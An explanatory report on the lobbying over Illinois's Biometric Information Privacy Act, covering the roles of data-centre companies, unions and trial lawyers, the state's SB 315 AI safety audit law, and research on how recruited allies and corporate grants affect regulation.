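Illinois legislators unanimously passed the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) in 2008. Companies must get informed written consent before they collect a fingerprint, voiceprint or face scan, as Land Line's *Truckers keep data privacy lawsuit against Union Pacific on track* explains. They must also have a policy for destroying the data, and they may not sell it. According to National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Reins in BIPA Exposure*, people can sue for up to $1,000 for a negligent violation and up to $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one.

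The Illinois Supreme Court made violations much more expensive. It allowed people to sue without showing they had been harmed, and in 2023 it ruled that every scan counted as a separate violation. An employee had brought the 2023 case against the restaurant chain White Castle, which faced possible damages of more than $17 billion, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Employers May Expect Significantly Reduced Liability In BIPA Lawsuits*.

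Legislators responded in August 2024 by limiting each person to one payment for repeated scans of the same kind. At $1,000 a scan, a firm with 100 workers who each scanned a fingerprint four times a day, 250 days a year, could have owed $100 million for one year. Under the amendment it would owe $100,000. A federal appeals court ruled in April 2026 that the limit also applies to cases that were already pending. Biometric Update's *Illinois business community fighting for further reform of biometrics regulation* reports 107 BIPA lawsuits in the first nine months of 2025, compared with 427 in all of 2024.

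Most of these lawsuits have been against employers, so many of the people who benefit from BIPA are workers. Truck drivers, for example, won a $75 million settlement from the railway company BNSF. The largest payments have come from technology companies. Meta, Google and TikTok's parent company have paid a combined $842 million since 2020, according to The Real Deal's *AI giants warn Illinois privacy law could push data centers*. Facebook, now part of Meta, paid $650 million of that to settle claims over software that matched faces in users' photos.

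### Does the law drive data centres away?

The Data Center Coalition, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, says Illinois is "not even in the running" for billions of dollars of investment. Indiana has 37 large data centres planned or under construction, compared with five in Illinois. Andy Cvengros of the property firm JLL estimated that projects worth more than $100 billion had gone to Indiana, Wisconsin, Iowa and Michigan, as The Real Deal's *Data center boom hits privacy wall in Illinois* reported. Chicago was the second or third largest data-centre market in North America before 2022 and has since fallen to seventh.

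Part of the industry's complaint is that a data-centre operator may only rent out space and computers, and may not know that a customer has stored fingerprints on them. It then has no practical way to ask the people concerned for their consent. The operators say that they do not "collect" anything and want the law to exempt them. But when the radio station Cities 92.9 reported on their campaign, its main example of an AI company in trouble under BIPA was Clearview AI, which had taken photos from the internet for a face-recognition database. Clearview was using people's faces for its own product, not renting a server to somebody else.

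Hosts still have some reason to worry, because BIPA also regulates how companies keep and disclose data. The political columnist Rich Miller reported in *BIPA may snag energy omnibus* (2025) that some people thought the law already protected data centres well enough, but the companies did not want to take chances in court.

The greater risk is to companies that train or run face and voice systems. A company that used photos of a million Illinois residents this way without consent could still owe $1 billion after the 2024 amendment. Moving its servers to Indiana would not remove the risk, since the people in the photos would still live in Illinois. Facebook, Google and TikTok's parent all have their headquarters elsewhere and paid anyway. A data centre in Illinois might add to the risk if people from other states could argue that the violation happened there. This is probably the industry's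 best argument, but it applies much less to ordinary hosts than to companies that process faces and voices for themselves.

The evidence on lost projects is weak. The figures show that new building has shifted to other states but do not show why. Illinois still has 108 data centres, nearly twice as many as Indiana and Wisconsin combined, and Jim Zouras, a lawyer who brings privacy cases, points out that many of them went up after BIPA became law. Gerald Maatman has reason to support the industry's claim, because his law firm defends companies in BIPA cases. But in an email to The Record and Legal Newsline, which Cities 92.9 quoted, he said he did not know whether companies' investment decisions were "directly attributable" to the law, and called it one "data point" for them to consider.

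There are other explanations for the shift. The Daily Herald's *How to regulate data centers in Illinois* reports that companies or officials had cancelled data centres in six Illinois towns since the previous year, and that 13 towns had adopted moratoriums or other restrictions. State agencies expect electricity shortages by 2030, although developers described the state's supply as ample. Even Brad Tietz, the Data Center Coalition's lobbyist for the region, said it was too soon to know whether the changes unions proposed would be enough to bring the largest data centres to Illinois.

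The ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group, says collecting someone's biometric data without permission is a harm in itself. People can change a stolen password but not their face or fingerprints, so there is a good case for stopping companies before anything leaks. The ACLU also fears that an exemption for data centres would lead to broader cuts in privacy protection. The Illinois Trial Lawyers Association makes similar arguments, although its members earn fees from biometric privacy lawsuits.

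BIPA may well discourage some companies from building in Illinois, particularly those with their own face or voice systems. But nobody has shown how many projects the state has lost because of it.

### What the unions asked for

IBEW Local 134, the Chicago electricians' union, was among the first to support revisiting the law. The state AFL-CIO supported this too. Data centres provide nearly half of the local's work, and Don Finn, one of its officials, said the city should have 20 or 30 tower cranes instead of a handful.

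Miller's September 2025 column describes how union support could help the data-centre companies. Trial lawyers and unions are old allies, and both are important to the Democrats who control the legislature, so some unions had the task of overcoming the lawyers' opposition. A technology trade association could hardly have done that itself. An official of the lawyers' association told Miller that nobody had approached him yet.

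The Illinois Pipe Trades Association represents 30,000 plumbers, pipefitters and related workers. Its director, William Allison, called for changes to BIPA in the Daily Herald piece *Unlock new opportunities for Illinois by reforming data center law*. He wrote that the law had cost the state "dozens of potential projects" but did not name any. He promised that "targeted reforms" would keep people's data safe, with strict security standards, but did not say which parts of the law he would change. His main reason for changing it was that apprentices would need the work.

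Operating Engineers Local 150, whose members run cranes and other heavy machinery, had a more specific proposal. By August 2026 its lobbyist, Marc Poulos, was circulating a three-page plan on behalf of the local and a coalition of other building trades unions. It would let people sue only if they had suffered real harm, require companies to give more notice after a data breach, and restore the data centre tax incentives that Governor JB Pritzker had suspended.

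The rest of the plan would be stricter on data centres, which would have to supply their own power, use cooling systems that recycle water, and sign agreements on benefits for the local community. Secrecy agreements about a project would end once its developer had signed a binding contract to buy the site. Environmental groups had already asked for some of these requirements, and the head of the Illinois Environmental Council said it would probably support, or at least not oppose, several of them. A union speaking only for the companies would have had little reason to include these measures.

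Poulos told reporters that he had been one of the first to ask "should we be doing this in the first place?" and that he still worried about AI concentrating power in the hands of a few executives. He now thinks, however, that nothing can stop AI or the job losses it will cause, so unions should try to make sure companies build it responsibly. Local 150 also argues that data centres will otherwise go to states with weaker labour and environmental standards, according to ISACo's *BIPA Changes Emerge as Key Issue in Illinois Data Center Debate* (2026). But if AI is coming anyway, legislators have more reason to keep a law that gives people some control over how companies use their faces.

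The plan's requirement that people show real harm could also hurt other workers. A truck driver whose employer scanned his fingerprints without consent would probably have no case unless someone misused or leaked them. Labour representatives seem to have recognised this, because they suggested a narrower change, relaxing the rules for training AI but keeping the consent rules between employers and employees. That would protect union members at work, but companies could still use photos and recordings of them as members of the public.

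### What the legislature did

Legislators had four main ways to loosen BIPA in 2026, and they differ a good deal in whom they would affect.

| Proposed change | Main supporters | Who would lose protection |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt companies that only store or transmit customers' data | Data-centre operators | People who want to sue the host as well as its customer |
| Exempt the use of biometric data to train AI | Some of the largest technology companies; labour representatives suggested a narrow version | People whose faces or voices companies use for training |
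| Require proof of real harm | Local 150 and other building trades unions | People whose data a company took without consent but did not misuse or leak |
| Exempt certain fingerprint locks and time clocks | Illinois Chamber of Commerce | Mostly workers |

The exemption for hosts had the best chance of passing. Ann Williams, who chairs the House committee that handles such bills, doubted that legislators would accept sweeping cuts to the law but thought they might clarify it for companies that only store data. State senator Bill Cunningham, who led work on the 2024 amendment, also thought a clarification was possible but called an exemption for AI "a much heavier lift".

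By early December 2026 the legislature had adopted none of the four. The employers' bill on locks and time clocks, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB2838*, had gone back to the House Rules Committee in March. The unions had hoped to include their changes in a larger agreement on data centres, but talks broke down during the autumn session, as Capitol News Illinois' *Data center inaction* (2026) reported. The main disputes were over energy, water and diesel generators rather than privacy. Negotiators hoped to have a new text by 18 December, in time for a final session before newly elected legislators take office.

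The unions' influence had limits, even in a state where Democrats depend on them. Szalinski (2026), in *AFL-CIO holding back endorsements over 'widespread frustration'*, reports that the Illinois AFL-CIO had withheld its election endorsements in June out of frustration that union bills had stalled. On BIPA the unions also faced trial lawyers, who give Democratic legislators millions of dollars a year.

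### SB 315 and outside audits

The Illinois General Assembly also passed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in May 2026, with very little opposition. Like California's SB 53, it requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and it uses the same size thresholds. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, as in New York.

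Illinois went further than California by requiring an outside audit every year. The auditor must know the field, have no financial interest in the developer, and charge a fee that does not depend on its findings. The developer must publish the report, with any secrets removed, within 30 days of receiving it. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, a year later than The Paypers reported.

An auditor will check whether a company follows its own safety plan and has proper internal controls, so a company with a poor plan could pass. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a non-profit that helped to shape the bill, made this point in WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), and wants outside experts to judge the models' risks too.

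OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. A month earlier they had taken opposite sides on another Illinois bill, as Munis described in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (2026). OpenAI backed that bill, which, unlike SB 315, would have shielded developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, provided they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety plan. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

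The opposition came from TechNet and the American Innovators Network, which had both fought earlier state bills. NPR Illinois' *AI security debate emerges as “one of the most important issues”* (2026) reports that industry groups mostly accepted the bill's goals but considered the audits premature. Jeremy Kudon, the network's executive director, said in The Center Square's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026) that no American company was accredited to audit such models. That is a fair concern about the quality of the first audits. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, answered that specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the audits.

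*Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that Kudon also called the audits an "expensive requirement" for start-ups with few or no lawyers. But only developers with more than $500 million in revenue need an audit. Kudon replied that $500 million will not be much money as the industry grows, which is hard to reconcile with the concern about start-ups that have few or no lawyers.

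Legislators amended the bill at the request of Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the Secure AI Project and the state's emergency agency. They set qualifications for auditors, protected trade secrets, delayed the main duties from 2027 to 2028 and clarified that the bill created no new right to sue. Schweikert does not say which of the four asked for the delay. The Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May and the House by 110 to 0 six days later, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Pritzker signed it in July.

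Only the attorney general can seek SB 315's main fines, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*. The state's emergency agency can also fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file a yearly statement about its ownership and contacts, or for leaving false information in it. These limits probably help explain why large developers could accept the law. They can easily afford the fines, and only two state offices can pursue them, whereas BIPA exposes a company to claims from every person whose data it holds.

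No construction union is known to have taken a public position on SB 315, and Schweikert's account of the lobbying mentions none. The unions had little reason to get involved, because a company could not avoid the law's audits by building its data centres in another state. The law applies to any large developer that offers its model in Illinois, wherever its computers are.

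## How the cases compare, and whether recruited allies change outcomes

The table compares the campaigns. "None known" means that no payment for the ally's support has come to light, which doesn't prove that there was none.

| Rule opposed | Recruited ally | What the ally received | Payment disclosed? | Who bears the harm | What happened to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal limits on workplace smoke | Unions and labour groups working with the Tobacco Institute | Money for advertising, studies, conferences and training | Mostly not at the time | Workers who breathe the smoke | OSHA withdrew it in 2001 |
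| Federal silica dust limit | Contractors' associations | Hope of lower costs | None known beyond dues | Construction workers | Court upheld it in 2017 |
| Smoking ban in Atlantic City casinos | Local 54 of Unite Here | Hope of saving jobs | None known | Dealers and other casino staff | Stalled in the legislature |
| Fingerprint checks in Austin | Uber and Lyft drivers | Continued work through the apps | Campaign spending public | Passengers | Voters kept it in 2016, Texas overrode it in 2017 |
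| Employee status for California drivers | Ride-hailing and delivery drivers | Guaranteed earnings and some benefits | Campaign spending public | Drivers | Proposition 22 exempted the companies |
| Employee status for New York drivers | Machinists | Money and a role representing drivers | Amount and agreement secret | Drivers | Union agreed not to press for it |
| Insurance for ride-hailing accidents in California | SEIU | Bargaining rights for drivers | None known; the deal was public | Injured passengers and drivers | Legislature cut it in 2025 |
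| California's SB 1047 | Trade associations | Members' dues | Only in part | The public | Vetoed; a weaker law took effect in 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | American Innovators Network | Investors' backing | Main backers and lobbying contracts public | The public | Legislators weakened it; starts in January 2027 |
| Colorado AI Act | Hospitals, school districts, business associations | Fewer duties of their own | None known | Applicants for jobs, loans or care | Delayed, then largely repealed |
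| EU rules for high-risk AI | European manufacturers and airlines | More time to comply | None known | Workers and others the systems judge or endanger | Delayed by 12 to 16 months |
| State AI laws, through pre-emption | Start-up groups and Build American AI | Industry and investor money | Only in part | People whom state laws protect | Congress has not blocked them |
| Limits on data centres | Building trades unions | Construction work and training money | Training grants yes, shares of the joint campaign no | Neighbours and electricity customers | Some failed, others passed |
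| Illinois biometric privacy law | Building trades unions | Hope of construction work | None known | People whose faces, voices or fingerprints companies use | Unchanged in 2026 |

Many of these rules ended up weaker or later than their sponsors wanted, but the table can't be used to estimate a success rate because these disputes were large or bitter enough to leave good records. A company that quietly defeats a bill on its own leaves much less evidence. Payments to unions or labour groups appear in only three rows: tobacco, the New York drivers and data centres. In most of the others, the ally expected to gain from the rule's defeat whether or not anyone paid it.

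### What keeps an ally

A union seems less likely to side with a company when the union's own members bear the harm. The flight attendants' unions fit this pattern, but Local 54 does not, since some of its members also work in the smoke. The unions probably differed because nobody expected the smoking ban on aircraft to eliminate flight attendants' jobs. Members who are laid off lose their income at once, while a disease may take decades to appear, and union officers have to answer to members in the meantime.

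An ally should also stay longer if the benefit continues. Construction unions have good reason to stay with the AI companies while data centres keep being built, and less reason if the boom ends. But a steady benefit isn't always enough. Most New York unions deserted the tobacco industry even though it had funded its labour committee for more than a decade.

It also matters whether the ally's benefit depends on defeating the particular rule. An electrician's pay may depend directly on defeating the Sanders bill, but not on blocking state AI laws, and the electricians' union has defended the states' right to pass them. The link is weakest for the Flasher Barricade Association, which opposed SB 1047. Its members had almost nothing to gain from the bill's defeat, but joining a list of opponents takes very little effort.

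A rule's supporters can sometimes offer industry's ally what it wants, but the offer has to replace what the ally expects to lose. New York's health workers' union campaigned for a higher tobacco tax that would help pay for health insurance. In Colorado, state senator Cathy Kipp's tax breaks did not win over the unions, because they still expected to lose projects under her data-centre bill.

Of the four conditions, whether an ally depends on the rule's defeat best explains the AI cases, because it accounts for unions that work with AI companies on construction but oppose them on pre-emption. But all four conditions were drawn from the cases in the table, so those cases can't test them. The 2027 state legislative sessions will be a fairer test. If the conditions are correct, construction unions will keep fighting data centre bans but accept some limits where states guarantee union wages and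 steady work.

### What research on lobbying coalitions has found

Early studies found that groups lobbying in coalitions did no better than others, and sometimes did worse. Later researchers asked when coalitions help. Nelson and Yackee (2012) found that coalitions influenced US federal agency rules when their members agreed on a position and some could supply technical information. The unions that defended the silica rule had both advantages.

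Yackee and Simon Haeder later studied lobbying at the White House office that reviews agencies' rules, where the silica draft spent two and a half years. They used more than 1,500 regulations to test whether lobbying there has more effect when different groups agree. According to a summary published by LSE (2015), lobbying, especially by business, was associated with larger changes to final rules during the review. This is worrying because the public can see much less of this stage than of an agency's hearings and written comments.

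Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, examined comments that organisations had signed jointly on nearly 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions of different kinds of organisation, but not from business-dominated ones. A union or a charity may therefore be a more useful ally to a company than another trade association.

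The effect of recruited allies seems to depend on how much attention an issue gets. In *When Diversity Works*, Junk (2019) studied whether 122 coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom got the policies they wanted. More diverse coalitions were significantly more successful than less diverse ones on issues where many groups were lobbying, but less successful on issues where few were. Junk argues that politicians worry more about broad support when many people are watching, and that unlike partners find it easier to cooperate under pressure. If the same holds in the United States, a union's support is most useful to an AI company in a public fight over a data-centre ban, and may be no help, or even a hindrance, in a technical argument over who counts as "collecting" a fingerprint.

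The political scientist Geoff Lorenz found a similar advantage in Congress, which he describes in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*. He used MapLight's records of groups' public positions on more than 4,700 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014. Committees were more likely to take up a bill if its supporters came from many industries and causes. Other things being equal, large coalitions tended to do worse than small ones. Campaign donations had almost no link to whether a committee took up a bill. Lorenz argues that committee chairs have little time and treat varied support as a sign that a bill can pass.

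This research is about moving bills forward, whereas most companies in the table wanted to stop a rule. Cohen, Struthers and colleagues also studied how bills advance. They found that letters of support from smaller and less politically active groups made California climate bills more likely to pass committee, particularly when the letters came from different kinds of organisation. Both findings apply better to pre-emption, because companies need Congress to pass it. Lorenz found that diverse coalitions mattered more when different parties held Congress and the presidency, as they will from January 2027. Because unions oppose pre-emption, companies will find it harder to assemble such a coalition.

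Measuring diversity by the range of industries on a list also fails to account for each group's influence with legislators. A barrier suppliers' association adds as much variety to a letter as a union that sends hundreds of members to the statehouse, but legislators are unlikely to treat the two alike.

### Grants to charities and what followed

The best evidence on money concerns charities. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched grants from the foundations of large US companies with comments on federal rules between 2003 and 2016. The sample has 892 companies and 11,002 non-profits. In the year after a grant, a non-profit was 76% more likely to comment on a rule that the company that funded it also commented on. This is a relative increase, so a 1% chance would become 1.76%. On average, about 10% of a company's comments were on rules that a group it had recently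 funded also commented on.

After a company gave a non-profit a grant, their comments on the same rule resembled each other more than the comments the same pair wrote at other times. Grants made after the comments had no clear link to their wording, which makes it less likely that the company and non-profit simply had similar interests all along. The link between grants and commenting on the same rules was stronger for rules that many non-profits commented on, where companies presumably had more at stake.

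Bertrand and colleagues also found that an agency's explanation of its final rule was 0.16 standard deviations closer to a company's comment when a non-profit the company had recently funded also commented. If the scores follow a bell curve, this would move a company from the middle of the ranking to about the 56th percentile, a modest improvement. In these cases, agencies that usually name commenters also cited the company about a third more often. Controlling for the company's lobbying spending barely changed these results.

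However, an agency can cite a comment without changing its rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) describes Love's research on 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text, and agencies often cited comments they rejected, partly to protect themselves in court. The charity study is therefore stronger evidence that funded allies help a company get attention than that they help it change a rule.

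It also leaves open whether the grants changed anybody's mind. Companies may buy support, or they may fund groups that already agree with them so that those groups can afford to speak. The Florida branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, looks like a case of bought support. It received $225,000 from the utility Florida Power and Light and filed comments copied word for word from the company's lobbying material. Its director later said it had been clear that the branch had to support the utilities to get the money. Even when a group sincerely agrees, officials who don't know about the grant will think its comment is more independent than it is.

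These results may not fully apply to unions. The sample consists of charities, many of which depend on donors, while unions get most of their money from members' dues. The closest current parallel is a company's grant to a union-run charity, such as NABTU's TradesFutures.

### Research on AI lobbying

Researchers have mostly measured how much AI lobbying takes place, and have not yet measured how much coalitions change AI rules. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, found that 3,570 federal lobbyists worked on AI issues in 2025, about a quarter of all those registered. Because many lobbyists have several clients, there were 6,110 pairings of a lobbyist with a client. Companies and their trade associations accounted for 82% of these pairings, and unions, universities and advocacy groups for the rest. The US Chamber of Commerce had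 91 lobbyists who reported working on AI, more than Microsoft or any other client.

Public Citizen, which wants stricter AI rules, concludes that this lobbying has stifled federal regulation. Its figures show that companies have far more lobbyists in Washington, but not that the lobbying caused Congress's inaction.

Tran and colleagues extracted the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments about AI, submitted to federal agencies on 40 proposed rules and requests for information. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters. Government bodies, universities and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. This weakens the theory that AI companies overwhelm officials with technical material, at least in public comments. A company that recruits a university or a civil society group may also gain expertise as well as credibility, though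 the researchers did not test this. They excluded form letters from mass campaigns, citing earlier evidence that such letters have little effect on final rules. If that was also true in the 1990s, the tobacco industry's letter campaign against OSHA's indoor air proposal may have achieved less than the industry hoped.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Abeba Birhane and six colleagues searched 100 news stories for signs of companies shaping regulation to serve their own interests. They found 249 examples, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, and one of the most common was the claim that regulation stifles innovation. The count covers only what journalists reported, and the researchers say they can't establish cause and effect.

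*The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, by Khan, Akengin and colleagues, analyses 1,419 state AI bills from 2017 to 2026. The main obstacle to a floor vote was referral to a specialist committee, and agreement between the parties mattered most for whether a bill became law. A researcher could add data on which groups supported or opposed each bill to see whether construction unions or business coalitions made a difference at either stage.

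### Why it is hard to prove that an ally mattered

Companies are more likely to recruit allies when they expect a close fight, because recruiting takes money and favours. Suppose a company opposes 20 bills. Ten look easy to defeat, so it lobbies alone and defeats nine. The other ten look difficult, so it recruits a union each time and defeats five. If it would have defeated only three of the difficult bills alone, the unions helped it defeat two more. Yet its success rate is 50% with unions and 90% without them, which makes unions look like a handicap. This may be one reason why early studies found that coalitions did no good.

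Allies also choose which campaigns to join, which can lead observers to overestimate their influence. A union tends to join a campaign it already agrees with, and the legislators closest to the union may hold the same view. The bill might then fail even without a campaign, but the company's lobbyists would still report the union's help as a success. The AFL-CIO opposed smoke-free workplace rules before the tobacco committee existed, so the industry's money does not necessarily explain everything that came after it.

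Bertrand and colleagues reduce both problems by comparing the same pair of company and non-profit at different times. But they can't rule out that companies time their grants for moments when a group happens to agree with them. Such comparisons are also harder to make when a campaign aims to block a rule, because nothing changes if it succeeds.

For a single case, testimony from people with reason to know, such as Kipp, is often more useful than a count of failed bills. Her bill returns next year, which offers a rough comparison. If the unions switch to supporting it and it passes, that would be further evidence of their influence, though the election will also have changed the legislature.

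### What disclosure rules reveal and what they miss

US federal lobbying reports name the client, the lobbyists, the topic, the part of government they contacted and the amount paid, but not what the lobbyists said or exactly whom they met. The topic can also be vague. Tanglis and O'Grady counted 406 lobbyists who mentioned data centres in 2025, up from 68 in 2022, but note that this count would leave out anyone who wrote only "energy infrastructure". It would also leave out companies' work in the official consultations that shape regional electricity market rules, where a former federal energy regulator's firm represents the Data Center Coalition.

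Company foundations must list every grant above $5,000 on a yearly tax form, which is how researchers could trace the money to charities. The form doesn't cover a company's direct gifts or its executives' large personal gifts, and it arrives too late to help an official who has 30 to 60 days of comments to weigh. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimated that 6.3% of large US companies' charitable giving may be politically motivated. That would be two and a half times what the companies gave through their political action committees.

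Commenters rarely volunteer that they have received money from a company with a stake in the decision. When AT&T tried to buy T-Mobile, a homeless shelter in Louisiana and an employment agency in Michigan were among the non-profits that wrote to the federal regulator in support. Both had received money from AT&T's foundation, and neither mentioned it. Agencies could learn a good deal by asking every commenter to list recent funding from companies affected by the rule.

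Disclosure under election law is similarly uneven, since super PACs must report their donors but non-profits such as Build American AI need not. Even with a complete list of donors, voters may not know what a campaign is about if its advertisements avoid the subject. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) found that most of Leading the Future's early advertisements did this.

Supporters of AI rules also have allies with outside funding. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* reports that some conservatives distrust others on the right who took positions on AI after contact with liberal funders. A disclosure rule would have to apply to both sides, and readers could not tell from either side's funding whether its arguments were sound.

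Better reporting of grants would reveal little more about the construction unions, because AI companies already announce their training grants and lobbying reports don't list construction work as a payment to an ally.
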